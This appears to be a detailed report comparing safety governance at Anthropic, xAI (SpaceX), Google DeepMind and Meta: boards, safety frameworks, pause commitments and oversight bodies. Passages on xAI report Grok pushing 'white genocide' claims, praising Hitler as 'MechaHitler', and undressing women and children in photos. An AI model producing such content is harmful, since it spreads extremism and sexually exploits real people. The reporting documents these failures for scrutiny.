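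Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. The October 2024 version made one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for making sure the company followed it. This officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. They had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust before going ahead, but they didn't need either body's agreement.

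Anthropic gave the post that month to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who took over from Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders and members of Founder LLC. Kaplan is unusually hard to intimidate in the role because a chief executive can't easily push aside someone with an equal vote over the Class F share. But his listed holding of about 242 million shares was worth some $20 billion at the offer price, and even after he has given away 80% of it, he will have an enormous financial interest in the company's success. He also leads research. OpenAI has been criticised for putting safety under a research executive, and Anthropic had combined the two jobs in one person well before that.

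The 2024 policy also let staff report breaches to the officer anonymously and promised them protection from retaliation. Complaints about the officer were to go to a board member. California's SB 53 now requires such a channel. Neither the policy nor the statute sends complaints to the trustees, who have the least to lose from hearing them.

Going public may do more for disclosure than any of these channels. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that a listed company has to answer many more questions, because securities law requires it and because the company wants investors' trust. Anthropic's amended registration statement, for example, disclosed that the company had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. But securities law focuses on what matters to investors, so it may not require a company to disclose a false tip to the police, which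 would not move the share price.

### The end of the unilateral promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Wall Street Journal, which Fried and Reiter quote, reported that the company would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released one as good or better.

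Under the 2024 rules, the chief executive and the scaling officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees could therefore comment on a change but not block it. The directors they had elected did not become a majority of the board until seven weeks later.

Anthropic's reason was competition. Kaplan told TIME that month that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its rivals pressed ahead. This argument has some merit. If one developer stops and four continue, the world still gets the dangerous model, and the most cautious company has less money and influence to make it safer. Fried and Reiter, who aren't defending Anthropic, make a similar point about the trust when they argue that guardians at one or two companies do society little good if other companies rush to take up the projects those companies abandon.

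Critics answer that every developer can say the same about the others, so nobody ever stops. They also point out that the promise was valuable only because it would have held when it was hard to keep. A company can pause more easily when it is ahead of its rivals than when it is level with them, which is when the pressure not to pause is greatest.

The change also weakened the position of employees who judge the risk. An employee who showed that a model was too dangerous for its safeguards could previously point to the company's promise to stop. Now the employee may be right about the danger and still lose the argument because a competitor has a similar model on the market. The executives and the board then decide what to do.

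Anthropic can point to limits it adopted without any rule requiring them. It limited access to Mythos Preview, and it says in its prospectus that it has chosen not to develop image and video generators, though this also left it more computing power for its other work. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, told The New York Times that it will choose "in favour of safety rather than in favour of making money".

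Others no longer believe this. On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

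Anthropic's own policy supports the complaint about racing, regardless of who signed it, because the policy now makes a pause depend partly on what competitors have released. The number of signatures is not evidence about any particular model, and people who want faster development are unlikely to object to Anthropic for the same reasons as people who want a halt.

Dario Amodei answered the general charge in an essay the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law covering every frontier developer that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His position is consistent with the February decision, because a law would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's trustees can press the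 company to wait, but they need the director in the shared seat to force it to.

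## xAI: safety work under one controlling owner

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, is a subsidiary of SpaceX. Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman and holds more than four fifths of its votes. Nobody else has power over xAI comparable to that of Anthropic's trustees, who can elect three directors whom the founders cannot vote out.

### From benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

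Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form much like the one Anthropic and OpenAI use. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. The change probably made little practical difference, because shareholders are the main people who can enforce such a company's duties, and Musk controlled xAI.

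xAI bought Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business on 2 February 2026. In the prospectus within SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company accounts for both purchases as deals between businesses under common control. Musk, in other words, was on both sides.

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Musk had 85.1% of the votes beforehand, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and 82.4% afterwards, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026).

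Under the prospectus, Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. All shareholders vote together on the rest, and Musk has a majority there too. If he sold enough shares to lose his overall majority, he could still choose most of the board as long as he held more than half of the Class B votes. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that these rights have no end date. A Class B share loses its extra votes only when its owner transfers it.

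SpaceX's directors stand for election every year, so Musk can replace any of them at the next election. Only a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk from the board or his leadership positions. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that in most companies with two classes of shares, the board keeps at least the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive. SpaceX's directors lack that authority, which OpenAI's board used to dismiss Sam Altman.

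Musk once argued for less control than this. In early 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, before making it a leader in AI. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) quotes him as writing that this would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned".

### A board without an AI safety committee

SpaceX is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and told investors it would use some of the resulting exemptions. Its board nevertheless classed five of the original eight directors as independent. One of the five, Ira Ehrenpreis, also sits on Tesla's board, according to Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*. Roelof Botha joined as another independent director days after the listing. He was PayPal's chief financial officer when Musk ran it, according to Bloomberg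 Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). He also has a family member on SpaceX's payroll, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia’s Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO*.

Antonio Gracias, whom the board did not classify as independent, has a direct interest in how fast xAI grows. Subsidiaries of his investment firm have agreed to leases worth about $20.2 billion for xAI's computing infrastructure, according to a Reuters factbox carried by KFGO. He also sits on the committee that handles executives' pay and nominates directors.

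The prospectus lists only that committee and the audit committee, and neither has AI safety among its stated responsibilities. The full board oversees the company's most significant risks, but management is "principally tasked" with assessing them. The directors can set up another committee at any time, and they will need one soon to meet the White House Accord.

As of early December 2026, SpaceX had not publicly named the external auditor or the board committee that the accord calls for, though neither deadline had passed. Stan reports that SpaceX must also announce a roadmap for its technical controls by the end of December.

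Few directors could serve on such a committee. Donald Harrison qualifies as independent, but he could hardly review unreleased Grok models because he is a senior executive at Google, one of xAI's main rivals. Luke Nosek sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it, so he has at least some background in AI. Botha and the other two members of the audit committee might take on the extra work. Musk could vote any of them off the board at the next annual meeting.

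### Who is responsible for safety

xAI (2025) published a draft risk management framework in February of that year. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised an update within three months. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported in May that none had appeared, and that the nonprofit SaferAI had rated the company's risk management "very weak". The next version, from xAI (2025), is dated 20 August.

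The August framework and a December version that xAI (2025) wrote to comply with California's SB 53 both outlined numerical thresholds for judging a model's risk. The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but contains no numbers. A company is less exposed to SB 53's penalties if its framework contains nothing measurable.

In the June framework, xAI (2026) makes safety evaluations a condition of public release and commits to releasing a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but does not say who determines this. The one-paragraph governance section names no person or committee. Elsewhere xAI refers to "risk owners" without giving names or job titles. OpenAI and Anthropic can overrule their own reviewers, but outsiders know which group or officer gives the advice, whereas they can't tell whether xAI has such a reviewer.

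xAI's plans for incidents also leave it discretion. They say it "may" shut down a dangerous system and "may" review what happened afterwards. xAI commits to reporting to the authorities when the law requires it, but does not promise to tell victims or the public.

#### The safety staff

The best evidence about the size of xAI's safety team comes from Devin Kim, an early engineer who is suing the company. He told New York City Council in October 2026 that three of xAI's 200 technical employees worked on safety training during his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Kim left in September 2025, so the number may be out of date, and safety training is only part of safety work.

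Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he says in his lawsuit that he had scheduled a presentation of his findings and recommendations, but Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and a co-founder of xAI, dismissed him before he could give it. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when that report appeared, and no court has ruled on the claim. Three others who worked on safety at xAI announced their departures soon afterwards, CNN reported in January 2026.

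SpaceX showed little willingness to discuss any of this. It missed the council's first hearing, on 5 October, and testified on the 16th only after a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). Its witness, a government affairs manager, said under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. She may well have been telling the truth, but a company discloses very little when its witness doesn't know about a public lawsuit over its safety practices.

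#### Model cards

Developers usually publish a model card, or system card, with each major release to describe the model's tests and limits. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without one, even though Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release, so it could inform users but not influence the decision to release the model.

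xAI has since published model cards more regularly. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day the model came out, and several later models also have cards. The Grok 4.1 card and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) both report how often the model refused harmful requests. The company tested this with its own private set of questions and had another AI model grade the answers, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The cards' emphasis has also changed. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the business's new trading name, SpaceXAI, states that its "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities.

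Microsoft, which distributes Grok 4, provided some of the most useful independent evidence by testing the model before offering it to its cloud customers. Microsoft warns on its product page, *Grok 4*, that the model was less aligned than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content. Microsoft could publish this warning because Musk does not employ its testers and because it has its own customers to protect.

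### The prompt changes of May and July 2025

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot and that users don't normally see. Adding a few words to it can change how the chatbot answers millions of people, without retraining. Control over the prompt is therefore a good test of whether a company's internal checks work.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. The replies stopped the same day. On 15 May, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on the 14th, bypassing the company's review process and directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Musk had often posted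 about the same subject. His posts aren't evidence that he ordered the change, but as owner, he could have settled the question by publishing the investigation's findings.

The second episode began less than eight weeks later. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. xAI now published its prompts, so outsiders could soon see that it had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts, restricted the bot and withdrew the instruction.

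Four days later xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" (quoted in The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Company Announces $200 Million Deal with Trump Administration*, 2025). xAI blamed "deprecated code" in an update that had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by X's users. The company gave more detail than it had in May, including the time of the update and some of the instructions involved, but it didn't say who had written or approved the update. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

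No regulator forced either correction. A Turkish court restricted some of Grok's content, but only after xAI had begun to act, and members of Congress wrote to ask how the July episode had happened, as The Verge noted. Public embarrassment was probably enough to prompt both corrections. xAI did not lose much business as a result. On 14 July, it announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

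The safeguards introduced in May did not prevent the failure in July. They were aimed at unauthorised changes by employees, but the July update seems to have been authorised. A review process is much less useful against a change that the company's leadership wants than against one made by a rogue engineer.

### The sexualised images of early 2026

In late December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures with Grok, and many used the feature to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Dataconomy had reported seven months earlier that Grok would undress women in photographs on request, so xAI had reason to expect this.

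The feature was a product decision, and this time nobody blamed a rogue employee or old code. Musk may have influenced how few limits the feature had. CNN, citing an unnamed source, reported that he had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had objected to restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. If that is right, the safety staff were arguing with Musk, whom nobody at the company could overrule.

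On 9 January X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but let people pay to make them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on the 12th. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own on the 14th. The same day X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit real people into revealing clothing. Bonta then sent a cease and desist letter, reported by The Verge, demanding that xAI halt the illegal material. The European Commission opened an investigation later that month.

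Governments seem to have forced X to adopt the new restrictions, though they didn't write them and X might have adopted them anyway. X's first response left the feature open to anyone who paid, and the broader one came only after two countries had blocked the service and two regulators had opened investigations. X's announcement of the 14th set out the new limits but did not explain how the feature had come to be approved.

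The restrictions did not end the problem. At the October hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, showed that Grok could make a sexualised image of her within seconds. She said the tool also offered ways to make the image more sexual, according to EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX*. Kim told the same hearing that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. If so, some of what outsiders saw as safeguard failures may have been company policy.

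### The case for a single owner

A serious argument for Musk's kind of control is that an owner who cannot be outvoted can hold back a model at once, without persuading a board or fearing that investors will replace him. He can accept a loss that would end a hired executive's career. If something goes wrong, everyone knows who was in charge. Musk has also warned about the dangers of AI for longer than most of his rivals, so he might use this freedom to be cautious.

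The best evidence for this view comes from Kim's lawsuit, even though he is suing Musk's companies. Kim says Ba flouted Musk's directives to establish proper safety processes. The complaint alleges that Ba misrepresented measurements of a coding model to try to avoid a legally required audit in Europe, that Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poorly performing one, and that "Mr. Musk ultimately had to intervene." An owner with less authority might not have been able to overrule Ba, a co-founder.

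The same account also shows how much depends on the owner's attention. Ba allegedly ignored Musk's instructions repeatedly and was still able to dismiss the engineer who complained. Musk runs several companies and can't follow every dispute. A safety team that reported to a board committee could have taken its concerns there. At SpaceX, the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires leads to directors who owe their seats to Musk.

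xAI dealt with the two prompt failures within about a day but took roughly two weeks to deal with the image feature, though switching it off would have been no harder. Because one owner controlled the company, a quick decision was possible in all three cases. xAI acted quickly only when the fault embarrassed the company and the fix did not require giving up anything Musk was known to want.

The claim about accountability is even weaker. Musk is answerable in that everyone can blame him, but no one inside the company can act on that blame. The checks that have worked on him came from outside. According to the prospectus, a 2018 settlement with the US securities regulator required him to pay a $20 million penalty, step down as Tesla's chairman for three years, and have his statements about Tesla cleared in advance. The settlement does not cover his statements about Grok.

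A large owner bears much of the loss if the company's value falls, unlike the founder with 15% in the earlier example. But the women in the edited photographs bore the harm in January, and that harm did not necessarily lower the share price. Musk's pay also rewards growth. About 302 million of his Class B shares, which he can already vote, vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and builds data centres in space that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

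Outside investors have asked mainly for information. Steven Adler and Page Hedley, former OpenAI employees who founded the watchdog Guidelight AI Standards, wrote in a letter described by Encode that xAI's record warranted scrutiny but had not "foreclosed a better future for the company". They wanted SpaceX to disclose more so that investors could judge its AI risks. Outside investors hold less than a fifth of the votes, so they could sell their shares in response but could not change who runs the company.

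## Google DeepMind and Meta: separate bodies inside founder-controlled companies

Founders also control Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of Meta's. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked Google to put the technology the lab was building under a separate body that management couldn't overrule, and Google refused. Zuckerberg created such a body at Meta, the Oversight Board, and gave it the final say on whether individual posts stay on Facebook and Instagram.

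### What DeepMind asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. In the year before the sale, while the founders could still refuse to sell, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google, which relayed an investigation by The Economist's magazine 1843. It barred Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) that DeepMind created.

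All three founders were rumoured to be on the ethics board, but Google and DeepMind would not reveal its members. A person familiar with the sale told 1843 magazine that the arrangement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. The founders seem to have been less sure, because they then spent years negotiating for a different structure. One likely reason is that Google now owned DeepMind, the other party to the contract, and could probably get it to agree to an amendment unless someone outside both companies had the right to object. It isn't publicly known whether the founders or the ethics board had that right.

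The later talks were about ownership. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that DeepMind's managers suggested a partial spinout or a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. A partial spinout would have left Google owning only part of the company. The nonprofit structure would have gone further. Many British nonprofits are companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders, so Google might have had no shares with which to elect DeepMind's board. According to The Verge Today, the founders argued that a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

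Google ended the talks in April 2021, telling DeepMind that the nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money Google had put in. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion the same year. The refusal was reasonable by ordinary business standards, since Google would have been paying for a laboratory while others decided what happened to its inventions. But Google had accepted something close to those terms in 2014, at least on paper. The founders had more bargaining power then because they could refuse to sell, whereas by 2021 they could withhold only their own work.

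Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives reviewed DeepMind's work. Such a board could restrain DeepMind's researchers on Google's behalf, which was nearly the opposite of what DeepMind's founders had wanted.

A 2026 dispute suggests that the terms of DeepMind's sale now offer little protection. The forum post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* says that alignment researcher Alex Turner resigned. By his account, he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Defense Department use its models for nearly any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The post also says that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen. If so, either the condition had lapsed or nobody was able and willing to enforce it.

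### Who reviews Gemini models

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a forum that approves releases and a council that advises on longer-term issues. Google DeepMind has two more councils of its own, mentioned in its *Responsibility & Safety* and in its April 2025 post.

| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it does |
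|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Part of Google DeepMind | Approves model releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Recommends safety measures |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Advises Alphabet's board and management on long-term risks and opportunities |

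Only the Launch Review forum has a stated power to approve a model's release, and it belongs to the laboratory that made the model. Alphabet's directors take part through the Futures Council, where they sit alongside managers they are supposed to supervise. The council has no stated role in judging particular Gemini models.

Internal reviewers can still influence a release. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, a group of employees, played a key role in how the company released AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. But AlphaFold was mainly a scientific tool, whereas a delay to Gemini would affect Google's search, cloud and phone businesses.

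The reviewers' place in the hierarchy changed on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took charge, reporting directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) reported that employees saw this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Some insiders wondered whether Google had lost its way, partly because models had been delayed. The executive above the Launch Review forum is therefore probably also the one under most pressure to release Gemini models on time. OpenAI has had a similar arrangement since it put safety under a research executive.

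Hassabis, the founder who had bargained hardest for independence inside Google, no longer runs the laboratory. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Pichai announced in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He has also asked for outside oversight by a standards body for frontier AI within the US government, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

#### Safety cases

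Google's policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. In February 2025 Google DeepMind announced a stricter process for models that reach one of the levels for misuse. Staff write a safety case, and "the appropriate corporate governance body" reviews it before general release. The announcement did not name that body.

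SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by September Google DeepMind had extended the reviews to large internal rollouts of some models. This was a substantial improvement, because a company can use a dangerous model on its own systems for months without any outsider knowing it exists. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on 17 April, added a governance section. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

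#### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users of its Gemini app within days. It published no safety documentation for about three weeks, and the first model card was short. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published the card about two months before general availability.

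*Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argued that the release broke promises Google made to governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. That August, sixty British parliamentarians supported the complaint. Google answered that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

It is debatable whether Google violated the commitments as written. The commitments require companies to be open about how they assess risks, but they set no deadline for a report on each model and allow companies to withhold sensitive commercial information. PauseAI has the stronger argument about the reports' purpose, because a report published three weeks after a model's public release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model during those weeks.

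Google also chose to label a model "experimental" even though anyone with an account could use it. Its rule on safety cases similarly depended on "general availability". A company that defines these terms can delay its own checks without breaking a rule.

Google has since become much more forthcoming. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed its 217 pages but found that Google sometimes switched between older models in its comparisons so that the new model always came out ahead. He could catch this because Google had published so many results. But the staff who chose what to measure and compare work for Google, which sells the model.

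### How Meta built the Oversight Board

Zuckerberg announced the Oversight Board in 2018, when public trust in Facebook was low after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. He said the company should not make "so many important decisions about free expression and safety on our own". The board began work in 2020.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for companies that might want a body like Meta's Oversight Board to reduce the risks of AI: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. Most of the Oversight Board's independence comes from its structure, its members' terms and its binding decisions. Its responsibilities limit it to a narrow role, and its resources have protected it less than they first seemed to.

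#### Structure and members

Meta put two legal entities between itself and the Oversight Board's members. It funds a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. The trust funds a limited liability company (LLC), which has its own staff and holds the members' contracts. Members therefore have no boss at Meta, and Zuckerberg can't simply order the board closed, as he could an internal team. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept an external board, because it takes power away from them. The weak point in Meta's version is that Meta appoints the trustees, who manage the LLC and formally appoint the members.

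Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who elect directors, the Oversight Board's trustees have no say in who runs Meta.

A special committee chose the Oversight Board's first members. A membership committee of the board now checks candidates' qualifications and background and proposes new members. Anyone may suggest a candidate. Members serve for three years and can renew twice. The board's charter lets the trustees remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for making decisions Meta dislikes. Schuett and colleagues recommend the same rule for any ethics board. By comparison, a majority of the OpenAI Foundation's board can replace members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee whenever it wants.

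Meta's Oversight Board had 22 members in 2023. They work part-time and reportedly earn six-figure salaries, which might make some of them reluctant to lose the post, but Meta's managers don't decide who stays.

#### Rulings

The members decide cases by a majority of those present. They may uphold or overturn Meta's decision on a post, and Meta must carry out the result. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of decision. Standard decisions examine a post in depth and include recommendations, while expedited decisions handle urgent cases quickly. Summary decisions cover posts on which Meta reversed its own decision after the board selected the case, so selecting the case was enough to change the outcome.

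In 2021, its first full year, the board decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14. The board picks difficult cases from an enormous number of appeals, so this 70% rate doesn't show how often Meta is wrong about posts in general. Meta has respected the rulings, according to the board's five-year review, as summarised in Particle News' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*. The board could not force Meta to restore a post if it refused. Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence of defying a board like this is liability for breach of contract.

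The Oversight Board's members have remained willing to embarrass Meta. In October 2026 they criticised it for removing posts about the "No Kings" protests against President Trump and about Brazil's election (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). Meta blamed technical glitches, though critics suspected suppression.

#### Recommendations

The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, but Meta only has to answer these recommendations publicly. Meta had answered 326 of them by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reported that Meta had implemented 75% of the board's recommendations.

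The 75% figure probably includes work in progress. In an appendix, Meta lists the status of 89 recommendations, 21 of which were complete. If the other 68 were unfinished, Meta could have completed at most 258 of the 326 recommendations, or 79%. For 75% to be complete, Meta could have turned down only about 13 recommendations in five years.

The same list shows that Meta has been slowest to act when the board asks it to change its rules. It had completed only 6 of the 43 recommendations about policy, compared with 8 of the 16 about transparency. This isn't proof of bad faith, because publishing more information is usually easier than changing what users may post.

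#### Money

Meta put $130 million into the trust that funds its Oversight Board in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. According to the Oversight Board, Meta cannot take the money back, and the trustees can spend it only on the board. Schuett and colleagues favour this kind of funding because a company that pays a board directly each year can use the next payment as leverage.

The arrangement protects money Meta has already paid, but not the board's future funding. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, from April 2026, reported that the company had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting a second round of layoffs. It is unclear how the cut fits with the 2024 commitment.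 A month before the article, Meta had praised the board in its report as an "industry-leading model of independent oversight".

In May 2026 Meta added $13 million to fund its Oversight Board through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. The money adds to the trust's existing funds, but it is less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 rate. In the announcement, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* (Carozza), the board's co-chair thanked Meta for supporting a degree of public scrutiny that other companies had not accepted.

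Platformer's sources linked the funding cut to the cost of AI infrastructure and a move from human moderators to automated systems, and nothing shows that Meta meant to punish the board. But a cut can weaken oversight whatever the motive, and the board's members now know that Meta can let the board decline by waiting. Meta also refers some cases to the board, and Platformer reported that these referrals had slowed. The board can still choose cases from users' appeals.

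One option Platformer listed was for the trust to set up a new body that would do similar work for other platforms. Schuett and colleagues had pointed out that an external board could contract with several companies. Such a board could survive losing one client, but it might have to compete for business by being agreeable.

### January 2025: a policy change without the board

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He reportedly consulted only a handful of people at Meta. He did not consult the Oversight Board, and one of its co-chairs said the changes came as a surprise, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

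Zuckerberg broke no rule by not consulting the Oversight Board, because Meta may ask it for an opinion on a policy but doesn't have to. The board's binding power covers individual posts, which it judges partly by Meta's own policies. When Meta relaxes a policy, the board has to start from the looser version in every later case. It also applies Meta's human rights commitments, which don't change when a policy does.

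The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a network of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and organisations, urged the members to resign together. There was a precedent in 2022, when nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced, without first consulting them, plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Axon paused the project within days, but the resignations effectively ended the board, so its members could not use the threat of resigning again.

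The Oversight Board's members stayed. They promised to examine the changes through their cases, and in April 2025 they rebuked Meta for acting "hastily". By staying, they kept their power over posts and could go on criticising the company in public. They also spared Zuckerberg the embarrassment of a mass resignation, and Meta did not restore the American programme. In September 2026 the board was still warning about the risks of replacing independent fact-checkers, which Meta planned to test in 16 countries outside the United States, according to the German news report *Meta* (2026). In its account of its first five years, the board acknowledged "frustrations" with its arm's-length role, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reported.

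### Why the board has no say over AI models

The Oversight Board deals with AI-generated content only after someone posts it. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the board found that a deepfake of a local politician contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up. The board would have no say over the release of a model that can make such videos, even if Meta had built it. Its remit is expanding instead to suspended accounts, with a trial of such rulings in 2026.

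The simplest explanation for this limit is commercial. If Meta loses a case, it restores or deletes a post, and its revenue hardly changes. A refusal to release a model could waste an enormous investment and give a competitor an advantage. Giving up power over posts had little effect on Zuckerberg's business and spared him some blame for unpopular decisions, whereas DeepMind's founders asked Google for control over what might become its most valuable asset.

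A board for AI models would also be harder to run. Members of Meta's board and their critics can read a disputed post, but judging an unreleased model would require test results, time with the system and people able to assess the tests. The company would control most of that. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold or delay information, or bury it in long documents. They also doubt that part-time members could properly review a company's risk management. An AI company could copy Meta's structure fairly easily, but the board would need far better access and a larger technical staff.

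Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company could let its ethics board appoint one or more directors. This would give an outside ethics board some influence over decisions beyond the cases it reviews, but in a founder-controlled company the directors it appointed would still be in the minority.

#### Who oversees Meta's own models

Meta's management decides when its own AI models are safe enough to release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework among twelve frontier AI safety policies. In the version published in February 2025, research and product teams assess a model's risks, with help from other reviewers where necessary. A "leadership team" then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. The framework focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and gives the Oversight Board no role.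 Zuckerberg can overrule the leadership team, and his decision is final within Meta.

Google and Meta both signed the White House Accord, so each should have an independent board committee that has begun meeting by 31 January 2027. As of early December 2026, neither Alphabet nor Meta appears to have named its committee's members. Alphabet's AGI Futures Council would not qualify in its present form because Google managers sit on it. At both companies, the founders have enough votes to replace any director who joins the committee.

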